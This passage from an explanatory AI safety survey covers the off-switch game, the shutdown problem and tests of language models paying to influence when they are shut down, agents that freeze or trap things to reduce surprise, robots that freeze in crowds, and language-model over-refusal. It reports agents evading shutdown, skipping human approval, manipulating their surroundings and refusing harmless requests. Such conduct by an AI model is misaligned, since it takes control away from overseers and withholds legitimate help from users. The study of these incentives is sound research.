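An agent might also accept shutdown because a press of the off switch gives it information about what a person wants. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that is trying to do what a person wants but is unsure what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

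Suppose the cleaning robot estimates a 60% chance that cleaning the laboratory is worth 10 to the owner and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Cleaning without asking is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the owner always decides correctly, asking is worth 6 on average, because the robot cleans only when cleaning is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that asking a perfectly rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is better if the action could be either good or bad. They compare this to the rule that free information never hurts.

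The robot in this game has no reason to make its shutdown permanent. Its score depends on what the owner wants, so if the owner later wants it back on, a restart would raise its score.

The robot's motive to check with the owner fades, however, as the robot becomes more certain. If it is 99.9% sure that cleaning is good, asking adds only 0.01 points, so it will act without asking if the question uses up more than that.

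People also make mistakes. In this example, where the two possible errors are equally bad, the robot asks only if the owner is less likely to be wrong than the robot would be acting without asking. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also finds that deference depends on the agent's confidence in itself and in the human. Sometimes the robot should ignore the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, for example, shouldn't show the child a big red off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human isn't fully rational, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

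Critics doubt that the robot will have the right kind of uncertainty. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) shows that if the robot's model of the possible reward functions contains an error, such as a wrong sign, it may ignore a shutdown command. The shutdown button, meant as a last resort when everything else has failed, then depends on the same faulty model as the rest of the robot's behavior. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that an agent might not value learning at all, or might doubt that it would learn what people really want.

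*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also studies this game. Perez describes the paper's solution as making the utility gap that rules out evading shutdown infinitely larger than any utility from the task. If a ranking like this also covered the chance that the button fails, the agent would put any check that lowered that chance ahead of all its work.

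### When the person knows less than the agent

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop the assumption that the person knows everything the AI does. In one example, an AI assistant has some code that should delete a user's files. The user knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

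| | Legacy code | Modern code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user does best to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, for an average of 1. If the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to 1.75. The best assistant therefore sometimes bypasses the off switch, even though it has exactly the same goals as the user and the user is perfectly rational. When it does ask, the user also learns that the code is modern.

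Garber and colleagues prove that the AI can always defer without loss if the person knows everything it knows. If the AI knows everything the person knows, it never needs to defer. Between these extremes, giving the person more information can make the AI defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, an assistant whose user saw only the first digit of the version number asked about both types of code. When the user saw the full number, the assistant asked about only one type and ran the other without asking, and the average payoff rose from 1 to 4/3. Allowing the AI one more possible message can also turn an assistant that always asks into one that almost never does. However, an AI that can report everything it has observed can always defer without loss.

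A person's approval is thus weak evidence that an action is good when the person lacks information that the agent has, and the agent stops asking for approval when asking would do more harm than good. Garber and colleagues note that this may still be worrying, since the payoff in the model may leave out some of what people care about. Their results assume that asking doesn't lower the payoff and that the game lasts one round. They don't know how often such cases arise in the real world.

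### No preference about how long to run

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems about why ordinary agents care about the shutdown button. As Thorstad summarizes the first, an agent can make a press more likely, make it less likely, or leave the button alone. If the agent prefers what it expects to happen without a press, it will reliably try to prevent one, and if it prefers what it expects after a press, it will try to cause one. For example, if the cleaning robot expects 10 points from running and 0 from being off, cutting the chance of a press from 50% to 40% raises its expected score by 1 point. Perez adds that patience and the ability to discriminate among options, which make an agent useful, can also strengthen its incentive to manipulate the button.

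The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent cares only about the results of tampering, not the tampering itself. Thorstad questions whether agents must be like this, and gives the example of a dog that would rather eat something disgusting but drops it when told to.

Thornley proposes removing the preference that the theorem relies on. The agent has preferences between courses of events of the same length but none between courses of different lengths. The cleaning robot would rather clean five offices in an hour than four, but has no preference between running for one hour and running for two. Having no preference differs from being indifferent, because an indifferent robot would choose the longer run if it came with one extra clean office, whereas a robot with no preference isn't swayed by small improvements to either run. According to *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic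 Choice*, such an agent plausibly won't spend resources to make one length more likely than another.

This would remove the motive to check whether a shutdown will happen or last. It might also remove any motive to repair a broken button, unless the designer builds that motive into the agent's preferences between runs of the same length. Thornley's definition of the problem doesn't include repairing the button or controlling helpers, so an agent could solve it without meeting Soares and colleagues' fourth condition.

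To train such agents, researchers reduce the reward for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length. Suppose an agent does two runs, can't tell which one it is in, and gets half the usual reward for the second run if it is as long as the first. If each run is normally worth 1, always choosing the long run earns 1.5 in total, while choosing long or short at random earns 1.75 on average. The agent learns to vary the length and to do its task well at whatever length it has chosen. Early experiments used simple agents in grid worlds.

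Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method to agents using deep reinforcement learning and to two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The reinforcement learning agents scored 11% or 18% higher on usefulness than conventionally trained ones, depending on the algorithm. The researchers then put the language models in a situation unlike their training, where they could give something up to influence when shutdown occurred:

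| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts where influencing it was the likeliest choice | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

The second row is close to what Thornley's proposal calls for, but the first is not. An agent with no preference about when it is shut down should never give up anything to change the timing, and after training, Qwen still did so with a probability of 30%. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* describes the results as early evidence that the method could work for more advanced agents.

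Thorstad objects that technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax" by making models perform worse. The usefulness scores show no such loss in performance, but the tasks were simple. An agent whose job takes months would have more to lose by choosing at random when to stop.

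## Changing the world to make it easier to certify

The robot that cut its charging cable removed its owner's means of restarting it. This made it surer of staying off, though it had learned nothing about the owner. An agent can reduce many other doubts the same way, by simplifying the thing it is unsure of instead of learning more about it.

### Learning and simplifying

Information theory measures doubt about a state by its *entropy*, which is zero when the agent is certain and grows with the number of likely possibilities. The doubt that remains after the agent looks is, on average,

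H(S | O) = H(S) − I(S; O)

where H(S) is the entropy before looking and I(S; O) is how much the observations reveal about the state. Suppose a night guard is equally likely to be in any of eight offices, which is 3 bits of entropy. A camera that shows the guard's office removes all 3 bits by raising I(S; O). Locking the guard in one of the offices removes all 3 bits by lowering H(S). If an objective deducts reward only for the remaining doubt, it scores the camera and the lock alike.

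Learning is often cheaper the first time, but people move around, so what the robot learned yesterday is out of date today. A lock keeps working. Suppose checking the building deducts 0.2 points every night, and the robot discounts by 0.99 per night. Checking forever then deducts

0.2 / (1 − 0.99) = 20 points

so the robot would rather jam the staff entrance shut for good if that deducts less than 20 points and leaves no more doubt than the checks do. A robot that plans only a week ahead would do it for less than about 1.4 points. The longer an agent expects to work in one place, the stronger this legibility incentive becomes.

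The agent also has to be able to alter the source of its doubt. *Performative Prediction* (2023) distinguishes companies that can only learn their customers' habits in order to predict them from companies with enough power that they may also profit by steering those customers. Finally, the objective has to leave out most of what other people lose, as it did when the robot set off an alarm to empty the building. A sufficiently pessimistic agent with a mentor is a partial exception, because it gains nothing from an unprecedented change.

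In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott described governments doing something similar in pursuit of what he called "legibility". German foresters of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries replaced mixed woodland with straight rows of a single species, which officials could count and value from a table. The first crop did well, but later ones often grew poorly because the clearing had damaged the soil and the life in it. Peasants lost fodder, firewood and medicinal plants, which the timber accounts had left out. Planners also laid out cities on regular grids, which made them easier to police and tax, sometimes at the expense of neighbourhoods that had worked well for their residents.

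### Agents rewarded for a predictable world

Some researchers have built agents that earn reward for predictability itself, because they wanted the agents to take control of their surroundings. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, short for surprise minimizing reinforcement learning, use the reward

r(s) = log p(s)

where p is a model of how often the agent has met each state so far in the current episode. If the corridor has been empty 90% of the time, seeing it empty again earns log 0.9, or −0.11, and seeing someone there earns log 0.1, or −2.3.

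The agent was tested in environments that get worse unless someone intervenes. In the video game Tetris, blocks pile up until the player loses. After 3,000 rounds of training, the agent played without losing and matched an agent trained on the game's own penalty for losing. It kept clearing rows because a full board is an unusual sight. It also learned to dodge fireballs in the shooting game Doom and to keep a simulated humanoid from falling off a cliff.

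Berseth and colleagues estimated the entropy of the states each agent visited. Their agent's entropy was lower than a random agent's by 11.9 in Tetris and by 7.3 and 43.1 in two versions of Doom. A novelty-seeking agent's entropy was within 1.5 of the random agent's in all three.

In a maze with pursuing enemies, the agent could reach a safe room only through doors that moved between episodes. With an added bonus for exploring, it learned to search for the doors, which meant more surprise early on but much less later. An agent like this will accept temporary uncertainty to reach lasting predictability, as the robot does when it jams the entrance.

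The agent can also rearrange the world to fit a model it was given. When Berseth and colleagues initialized p with an image of a checkerboard pattern on a Tetris board, the agent stacked the falling blocks into something like a checkerboard.

### Watching things or stopping them

An agent that sees only part of its surroundings has an easier way to avoid surprise, which is to look elsewhere. Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Information is Power*, wanted an agent that would deal with moving things even when they were out of view. Their agent keeps a belief q about the hidden state and an average q̄ of its beliefs so far in the episode. They compared several rewards, each averaged over the agent's current belief:

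- certainty: log q
- information gain: log q − log p, where p is what the agent predicted before looking
- niche creation: log q̄
- IC2, their main proposal: log q̄ − log q

Suppose a particle jumps at random among four cells. Once the averages have settled, the agent earns this much per step:

| | Certainty | Information gain | Niche creation | IC2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignore the particle | −1.39 | 0 | −1.39 | 0 |
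| Watch it | 0 | 1.39 | −1.39 | −1.39 |
| Stop it for good | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The certainty reward penalizes remaining doubt, and it is the same whether the agent watches a single particle or stops it. When two particles are too far apart to watch together, the agent gets 0 for stopping both but −1.39 for watching one, because it remains unsure of the other.

Rhinehart and colleagues tested these rewards in three simulated worlds. The first was a 15-by-15 grid with an empty room and a room containing five moving particles. The agent saw only the 5-by-5 area around it and could freeze any particle in view. The second was a Doom arena where the agent turned and shot approaching monsters from a fixed position. The third was a large room with a bouncing box that the agent could freeze or pin against a wall. They trained each agent for five million steps, without rewarding it for kills or captures,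 and ran 150 test episodes.

The SMiRL agent, which treated its camera image as the whole state, tended to hide. In the grid it often sat in the empty room while the particles kept moving in the next one. The information-gain agent found and watched the moving things but left them alone. The IC2 agent froze the particles and the box and reliably shot the monsters. In the table, IC2 gives stopping a particle and ignoring it the same score, so the formula alone doesn't explain this behavior. Rhinehart and colleagues suspect that IC2's second term encourages the agent to explore, which helps it find things to stop.

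In Doom, the niche-creation agent combined hiding with control. It shot the monsters it could see at the start, then turned back and forth over the stretch of arena it had just cleared. The certainty agent behaved similarly but killed fewer monsters.

These results suggest rewarding an agent for what it learns instead of penalizing it for what it doesn't know. Such a reward gives the agent a reason to keep things moving, because it can learn nothing more from a particle that has stopped. Rhinehart and colleagues note that the agent may even cause chaos that it only partly understands. An agent rewarded for both information gain and niche creation tended to trap the box without freezing it, so that the box bounced between the agent and the wall on every step.

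Rhinehart and colleagues intend their method to produce control, but they warn of risks in some settings. Several robots using it in one place would probably learn to trap or disable each other. A robot without safeguards might also learn to trap or destroy living things around it, unless it estimated that cooperating with them would reduce its uncertainty more.

### The dark room

Neuroscientists had already debated whether the *free-energy principle* implies an agent that hides. The principle holds that living things perceive and act to keep surprise low, where a sensation's surprise is its improbability under the creature's model of the world. Critics objected that an animal following it should find a dark, unchanging room and never leave. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) debate this objection as a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher in *Free-Energy Minimization and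 the Dark-Room Problem*.

Friston replies that the principle concerns H(s | m), the average surprise of sensations s given the creature's model m, not H(s), the variety of the sensations alone. A dark room has little variety, but a creature that expects a rich, stimulating world would find it surprising and leave. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* adds that such expectations can be innate, like an aversion to dehydration. Friston counts animals that live in caves as creatures that expect the dark.

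Thornton objects that the agent's behavior now depends entirely on how it assigns probabilities. In his example, four camera robots at a football stadium all minimize surprise, and each sees a pink blob. One robot crashes into a barrier while trying to sharpen the blob's edges. Another expects blobs and does nothing. A third expects checkered textures and wanders off until it finds a tartan flag. The fourth recognizes the blob as an elephant on the pitch and flees. Friston answers that evolution, or a designer, selects the robot with the right model.

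That may be a fair answer about animals, but a designer must still specify what the agent should expect. Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, point out that a reward for low surprise with no preferences built in gives the agent no reason to avoid the dark room. In a static maze, such an agent ends up doing nothing. Berseth and colleagues avoided this by choosing unstable worlds, and *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lets the agent choose between minimizing and maximizing surprise according to how much control it has.

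Furutanpey and Dustdar instead reward the agent for learning how the world works and deduct reward for randomness that learning can't remove. The agent explores while there is something to learn. After that, only the deduction remains, so the agent prefers actions with predictable results and would presumably make its surroundings more predictable where it can.

Built-in expectations can stop an agent from hiding in a dark room, but the agent may still control its surroundings to make them match those expectations. A robot that expected to find everyone at a desk would leave the room, but it could also lower its surprise by keeping people in their chairs.

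### Forecasts that change what they forecast

An agent that only makes predictions can also have an incentive to make the world easier to predict, if people act on its predictions. Suppose a forecaster scores 1 minus the squared difference between its forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An accurate forecast of 50% scores 0.75 on average, and an accurate 90% scores 0.91. If announcing 90% makes the event 90% likely, the forecaster gains by announcing it, whether or not anyone wants the event. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) gives "a dead human is much more predictable than a live one" as the worst case.

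Better calibration doesn't solve this, because the forecast of 90% already comes true 90% of the time. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) shows that some scoring rules can make forecasts as accurate as the designer likes when there are only two outcomes, but that none can when there are more. *Joint Scoring Rules* proposes a zero-sum competition between forecasters, so that a more predictable world would help a forecaster's rivals as much as the forecaster.

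### Evidence under safety penalties

The agents that hid, froze particles or shot monsters earned most or all of their reward from predictability or information. An agent under a safety penalty also earns reward for its task, which may be worth more to it than keeping its surroundings calm. The designers had also given the agents an easy way to stop things, such as a single action that froze a particle. A cleaning robot would have to work out that using a lock has the same effect.

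Two results come closer to showing agents change the world to make it easier to certify. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) adds the SMiRL reward to an ordinary task reward, with a weight of about 0.12, in a simulation of energy control. Energy use became steadier than under the task reward alone, so a small weight can be enough to change the agent's environment. In the second result, some impact penalties caused interference, with agents knocking sushi off a belt to stop a customer from eating it. Those penalties were intended for safety, but they penalized change rather than uncertainty.

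The argument that penalties on doubt encourage agents to make the world easier to certify rests mainly on the form of the objective, as in Holtman's car factory and the worked model. The experiments make it more believable by showing that ordinary training finds such strategies when they increase reward. Berseth and colleagues suggest using their reward to discourage unusual behavior when a designer has misspecified the task. That would make it a safety penalty, and it would create the same incentive.

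### Limits on checking

A designer might fix the number of sensor readings in advance to limit how much the agent can do to reduce its doubt by checking. The agent could still reduce its doubt by making the world simpler. In the worked model, a limit of four checks kept the robot with w = 1,000,000 from going in. If that robot can also sound the alarm at a penalty of 3 points, it earns a net 7 points by emptying the building, so the limit on checking gives it a reason to sound the alarm.

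The designer could also drop the penalty on remaining doubt and have the robot take four readings, then go in unless one of them detects somebody. The robot then has no reason to sound the alarm beforehand. It still has a reason to sound it after a detection, because an empty office is worth 10 points to it and an occupied one is worth nothing.

### Scoring doubt as if the agent had not interfered

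A more direct remedy bases the penalty on the state that would have occurred if the agent had left things alone. The robot would lose w times the probability that someone would have been in the office without the alarm. At w = 1,000, sounding the alarm and then cleaning is worth 10 − 3 − 100 = −93, so the robot gains nothing by sounding it. A check that finds no one still lowers the penalty, because it is evidence about who was there anyway. Switching on the lights also still helps, because it lets the robot see better. Unlike the original penalty, this one distinguishes switching on the lights from sounding the alarm.

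The robot also gets no credit for changes that people would welcome. If it asks someone to step outside for five minutes and they happily agree, it is penalized as though they had stayed.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) develop the general method in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action, such as people's political beliefs. They draw a diagram with an arrow from each thing to whatever it affects. An agent can have an incentive to control something only if a chain of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to its reward. Under a *path-specific objective*, the reward is calculated as if the arrows into the delicate part had been removed. The agent can still affect the delicate part, but those effects no longer change its reward.

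To do this, the designer must estimate how the delicate part would have developed by default. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a policy the designer trusts, using a rule for how that part usually changes, or holding it at its present value. For the cleaning robot, the designer might simulate a night spent waiting in the corridor, use the staff's normal hours, or assume that everyone stays put.

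In their first test, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can barge them into the river. To judge the results, Farquhar and colleagues also calculated a score that deducts 11 points for barging, which the agents never saw:

| Agent | Behavior | Reward as written | With barging deducted |
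| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | Barges, then takes the short path | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long path | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, 10% random actions | Takes the short path only after barging by accident | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The last agent still responds to the person's position, so if they are already in the river, it uses the open path. But it no longer treats their position as something to change for its own benefit.

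Their other test used a simulated recommender system from Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. The recommender earns reward when users click, and users grow more interested in whatever it shows them. Under ordinary training, it gradually attracts predictable users and makes their tastes even more predictable. To prevent this, Krueger and colleagues kept moving recommenders to different groups of users, so that none benefited from the tastes it had shaped. This worked in their simplest tests, but in Farquhar and colleagues' runs it reduced the drift in tastes at first and increased it later.

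Path-specific objectives slowed the drift with no meaningful loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to the training time. They didn't stop the drift, since even random recommendations changed people's tastes. Accurate recommendations changed them faster because they showed each user the same topics more often. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing an incentive is enough only if the delicate part is *stable*, meaning that an agent with no incentive to change it is unlikely to do harm by accident. They know of no general way to prove that a part is stable.

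The default course of events is also hard to estimate. Beyond a single step, designers can't in general learn it from experiments, so they have to rely on a simulation or further assumptions.

The designer must also choose the delicate part carefully, because the objective leaves out the agent's effects on that part, good or bad. Marking people's whereabouts as delicate removes the robot's reason to chase them out of their offices, but also marking their injuries as delicate would remove its reason to avoid running into them.

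## What robots and language-model agents do in practice

When a robot moves through a dense enough crowd, many motion planners classify every way forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes pointless evasive movements. Trautman and Krause (2010) called this the *freezing robot problem* in *Unfreezing the Robot*. It usually counts as paralysis because the robot could typically have taken a path through the crowd, as Trautman (2013) points out in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*.

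### Why better prediction doesn't unfreeze the robot

The further ahead a robot's planner looks, the larger the area where each person might be. These areas soon overlap and cover every route, which *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) calls an "uncertainty explosion". Trautman and Krause found that neither the predictions of where each person will walk nor the uncertainty in them has much to do with freezing, though several research groups tried to prevent it by making these predictions more accurate.

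Suppose two colleagues walk side by side towards the cleaning robot and fill the corridor. One of them would probably step behind the other to let it pass, but the planner doesn't account for how people respond to the robot. Even if it predicts exactly where they would walk if the robot weren't there, it finds no gap, so the robot stops.

The planner's assumption about how people react can matter more than its safety standard. Suppose the robot takes a route only if the chance of a collision is at most 5%, and ten people each have a 5% chance of crossing its path. If the planner assumes that nobody reacts to the robot, the chance of a collision is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, and the robot stays put. If it assumes that each person would step aside nine times out of ten, the chance falls to 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 4.9%, and the robot goes. Raising the limit to just over 40% would also get the robot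 moving, but it would then enter crowds where people don't notice it.

### Trials in a cafeteria

In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested several planners in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. Over about three months, they completed 488 runs in which a wheeled robot had to travel six metres through the crowd. If the robot came within a metre of someone and neither was acting to avoid a collision, an operator stopped it and the run counted as unsafe.

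One planner predicted each person's path separately. Two others assumed that the robot and the people would all avoid each other. These two looked for the most probable combination of paths for everyone, and the robot followed its own path from that combination. The more elaborate of the two also accounted for the different places people might be heading, such as the pizza counter or the soda fountain.

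| Planner | Runs | Unsafe | Unsafe, adjusted for crowding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each person separately | 126 | 63% | 63% |
| Cooperation | 89 | 28% | 42% |
| Cooperation and several destinations | 108 | 19% | 32% |

The last column adjusts for crowding, because the cooperative planners happened to run in thinner crowds. It applies each planner's results at each level of crowding to the crowds that the first planner faced. This adjustment shrinks the best planner's reduction in the share of unsafe runs from more than two thirds to half. The adjusted figures are rough because some levels of crowding had only a few runs.

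The first planner assumed that people wouldn't react to the robot. It had trouble finding a safe path through the crowd, so the robot tried to creep along the walls. This made it less safe, because its movements weren't precise enough to avoid collisions there. Trautman and colleagues consider this behavior a form of the freezing robot problem, but the planner's model of people caused it more than any penalty on uncertainty did.

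A fourth planner is closer to the hard rules in the first section. It moved the robot straight ahead at up to 0.3 metres per second, predicted the next half second, and discarded any speed that made a collision too likely. Trautman and colleagues set that limit as loosely as they could while keeping the robot safe on every run. Above 0.55 people per square metre, the robot stopped and waited for the crowd to thin out. People driving the robot by remote control did better than the planners at every density and never needed an emergency stop.

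Here the rule did stop the robot, because no forward speed passed the test. But the robot also couldn't steer around anyone, and the trials didn't vary the limit, so they don't show how much of the waiting a looser rule would have prevented.

Stopping also made the robot harder to help. Trautman and colleagues note that people can't easily tell whether a motionless robot is switched off or waiting for them. Under the cooperative planner, a blocked robot rotated in place to look for a way through, which made its intentions easier to read. The researchers had given the robot a sun hat and a body the size of a human torso because people in the cafeteria kept overlooking it.

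Cooperation only partly solved the problem. The later *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* (2015) reports that the best planner performed about as well as human operators in crowds of up to nearly 0.8 people per square metre, but that the planners consistently failed above that density.

### When people don't make room

Planners that assume people will cooperate can also overestimate how much they will. *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 80 people, working in pairs, built towers of blocks while a robot moved between their tables. Each pair did five trials with different prediction methods. The robot ignored people, assumed they would stand still, assumed they would keep walking at the same speed, predicted their movement with a neural network, or planned on the assumption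 that they would cooperate.

The average prediction error did not reliably indicate how well the robot navigated, which fits Trautman and Krause's finding. But the method that assumed cooperation did no better than the simpler ones. In the tight space, people often did not make room for the robot even when it had made room for them. When the robot moved more efficiently, it often made people less efficient and less comfortable. If a robot's planning relies on people stepping aside, it may therefore avoid freezing by making them wait.

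Changing the penalties can also help. Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026), in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, warn that large collision penalties can encourage a robot to freeze. They also penalize the robot for coming too close to people, and in a crowd these penalties add up. If the robot loses 0.2 points for each person nearby, it loses 0.4 points near two people and 2 points near ten, even if none of the ten is any closer. Moving forward may then no longer be worthwhile, so Zhang and colleagues reduce the penalty per person as the number of people nearby grows.

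Zhang and colleagues trained a simulated robot in a space three metres square with 11 to 16 pedestrians and tested it with up to 21. It reached its goal in over 99% of episodes and did so without a collision in 86%, so in about 13% it arrived after hitting someone. A standard geometric planner was very safe but froze much more often, because in a dense crowd there may be no speed and direction that satisfies all its hard constraints. Large collision penalties may plausibly make learned policies freeze too, but Zhang and colleagues present this as a reason for their design, not as a separate finding.

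Another approach is to follow pedestrians who are moving in a useful direction, even if this takes the robot slightly out of its way. In *HiCrowd* (2026), a simulated robot that did this froze less often than robots using any of the other methods compared, on every dataset. Its route has fewer conflicts to be unsure about, so it can keep moving without accepting a higher risk or waiting for more certainty.

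*CoopUQ* (2026) describes trials with two small physical robots in four everyday settings. The robots sometimes ran out of time, mainly because they slowed down or went back and forth when surrounded by furniture and passing pedestrians. One suggested remedy is to adjust a robot's risk tolerance when it has been stuck for long. If this means accepting more risk, it has the same weakness as loosening the confidence bound in safe exploration, because being stuck doesn't make the surroundings safer.

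A robot can also stall when little is at stake. *The Irrational Machine* (Howard, 2025) gives the example of a grid with two almost equally good routes. If committing to a route carries a small penalty, waiting one more step can look slightly better each time the robot replans, so it never moves. Requiring it to take at least one step before replanning would break the deadlock. A robot can therefore stall even when its objective doesn't penalize uncertainty.

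### Driverless taxis at dark traffic lights

On December 20, 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm it is safe to proceed. Waymo (2026) said in a filing to the state's Public Utilities Commission that the cars wait for a reply, which usually comes promptly.

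At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal and replies slowed. Some cars stayed at dark intersections while they waited for them, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops there that lasted at least two minutes and in which, under the regulator's definition, the car couldn't proceed without help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and staff or emergency workers had to collect the rest. The count includes cars held up by traffic and other drivers. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day.

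According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), stopped Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the electrical substation that had caused the power cut. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that the city's emergency dispatchers called the company's hotline 31 times and that emergency personnel once waited on hold for 53 minutes. Waymo's representative told the commission that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

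A confirmation rule can work well for years and then suddenly fail when requests surge, because the wait for a reply depends on how many other cars are sending requests. Suppose ten remote workers each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so they can handle 20 a minute. At 15 requests a minute, a car gets a reply quickly. At 30 a minute, the backlog grows by ten every minute. After an hour, 600 requests are waiting, and a new one takes half an hour to reach the front. These numbers are invented, and Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote workers it has for each car.

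The dark traffic lights also made many cars unsure at once, when the people who could help them were busiest. Mentor designs that count how often one agent asks for help don't account for this, because each car may ask only rarely even if the fleet asks all at once.

Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some of the stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, so clearing the road could mean moving particular cars first. That is difficult for a system that treats each car separately.

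Waymo says the rule that cars must wait for confirmation caused some of the stops. This is the clearest real case here of inaction caused by penalizing what an agent can't verify, although the penalty was a hard rule and not a reduction in reward. Waymo's filing doesn't give the number of stops the rule caused or the number of mistakes it prevented at other intersections.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The two explanations are compatible, because a rule that makes cars wait for a person works well only when enough people are available, and managers can add workers or take cars off the road before a queue forms.

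Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation rule out of caution when its service was new. It can now mark an area as having a power cut, which gives cars there more context and reduces their requests for help. Like a second sensor on the cleaning robot, this information can resolve uncertainty without lowering the standard of safety. Staff also get an alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase.

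### When a language model should answer

A language model that is unsure of an answer can decline to give one. Kalai and others (2025) describe a scoring rule for this choice. A right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, answering is worth

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

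on average. This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t, so the model should answer only if its confidence is above t.

| Threshold t | Points lost for a wrong answer |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 99 |

The first row describes an ordinary exam with no penalty for wrong answers, where guessing is always worthwhile. In the last row, the model should decline even if it is 98% sure.

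The scoring rule penalizes only errors, but a model deciding whether to answer has to multiply the penalty by its doubt, as the cleaning robot does at an office door. An oversized penalty therefore has a similar effect. Suppose a wrong answer is as bad as a right answer is good, so that t should be 0.5, but a cautious developer sets it to 0.9. A model that is 80% sure then declines to answer, although answering would be worth an average of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points to the user. Because of this *over-abstention*, the user loses every answer with a confidence between 50% and 90%.

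A model can also abstain too much under the right penalty if it underestimates its own accuracy. Suppose the correct confidence threshold is t = 0.9, and the model reports 80% confidence in answers that are right 95% of the time. It declines all of them and gives up an average of 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points per question. Lowering the penalty would make the model answer more often, but the problem is caused by its inaccurate confidence estimates.

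To find out whether a model is underconfident or its threshold for answering is too high, a developer could make it answer the questions it had declined and check the results. The model would be underconfident if 95% of those answers were right, but if 80% were right, it would have applied the threshold correctly and any fault would be in the threshold itself. A high rate of abstention is consistent with either case, so it can't show that a penalty on doubt is to blame.

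### Refusing harmless requests

*Over-refusal*, in which a model turns down a harmless request, can arise in the same way. Suppose helping with a harmless request earns 1 point and helping with a harmful one loses L points. If the model thinks the request has probability h of being harmful, it should help only when

h < 1 / (1 + L)

With L = 99, the limit is 1%. If one in fifty people who ask which cleaning products are dangerous to mix intends to hurt someone, the model refuses all of them, including the 49 in fifty who want to avoid an accident. If the designer actually considers the harm to be worth only 9 points, perhaps because the warning is on the bottle, each refusal loses 0.98 − 0.02 × 9 = 0.8 points on average.

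More checking may not reveal why someone is asking. Curious and malicious people can send exactly the same words, so rereading the request can't separate them, and a person who means harm can lie about their reasons. Their intent is hidden from the model, much like the colleague asleep under the desk in the robot example. A model could instead limit the possible harm, as soft bumpers do on the robot, by naming the products to keep apart without explaining how to produce the most gas.

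This calculation makes a penalty on doubt a plausible cause of over-refusal, but it doesn't show that real models refuse for this reason. A model could also learn from its training examples to associate certain words with refusals, and then refuse a request containing those words even if nothing else about it is suspicious. In that case, the developer would do better to add examples in which the same words appear in harmless requests than to reduce the penalty for harm.

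### Comparing acting, abstaining and checking

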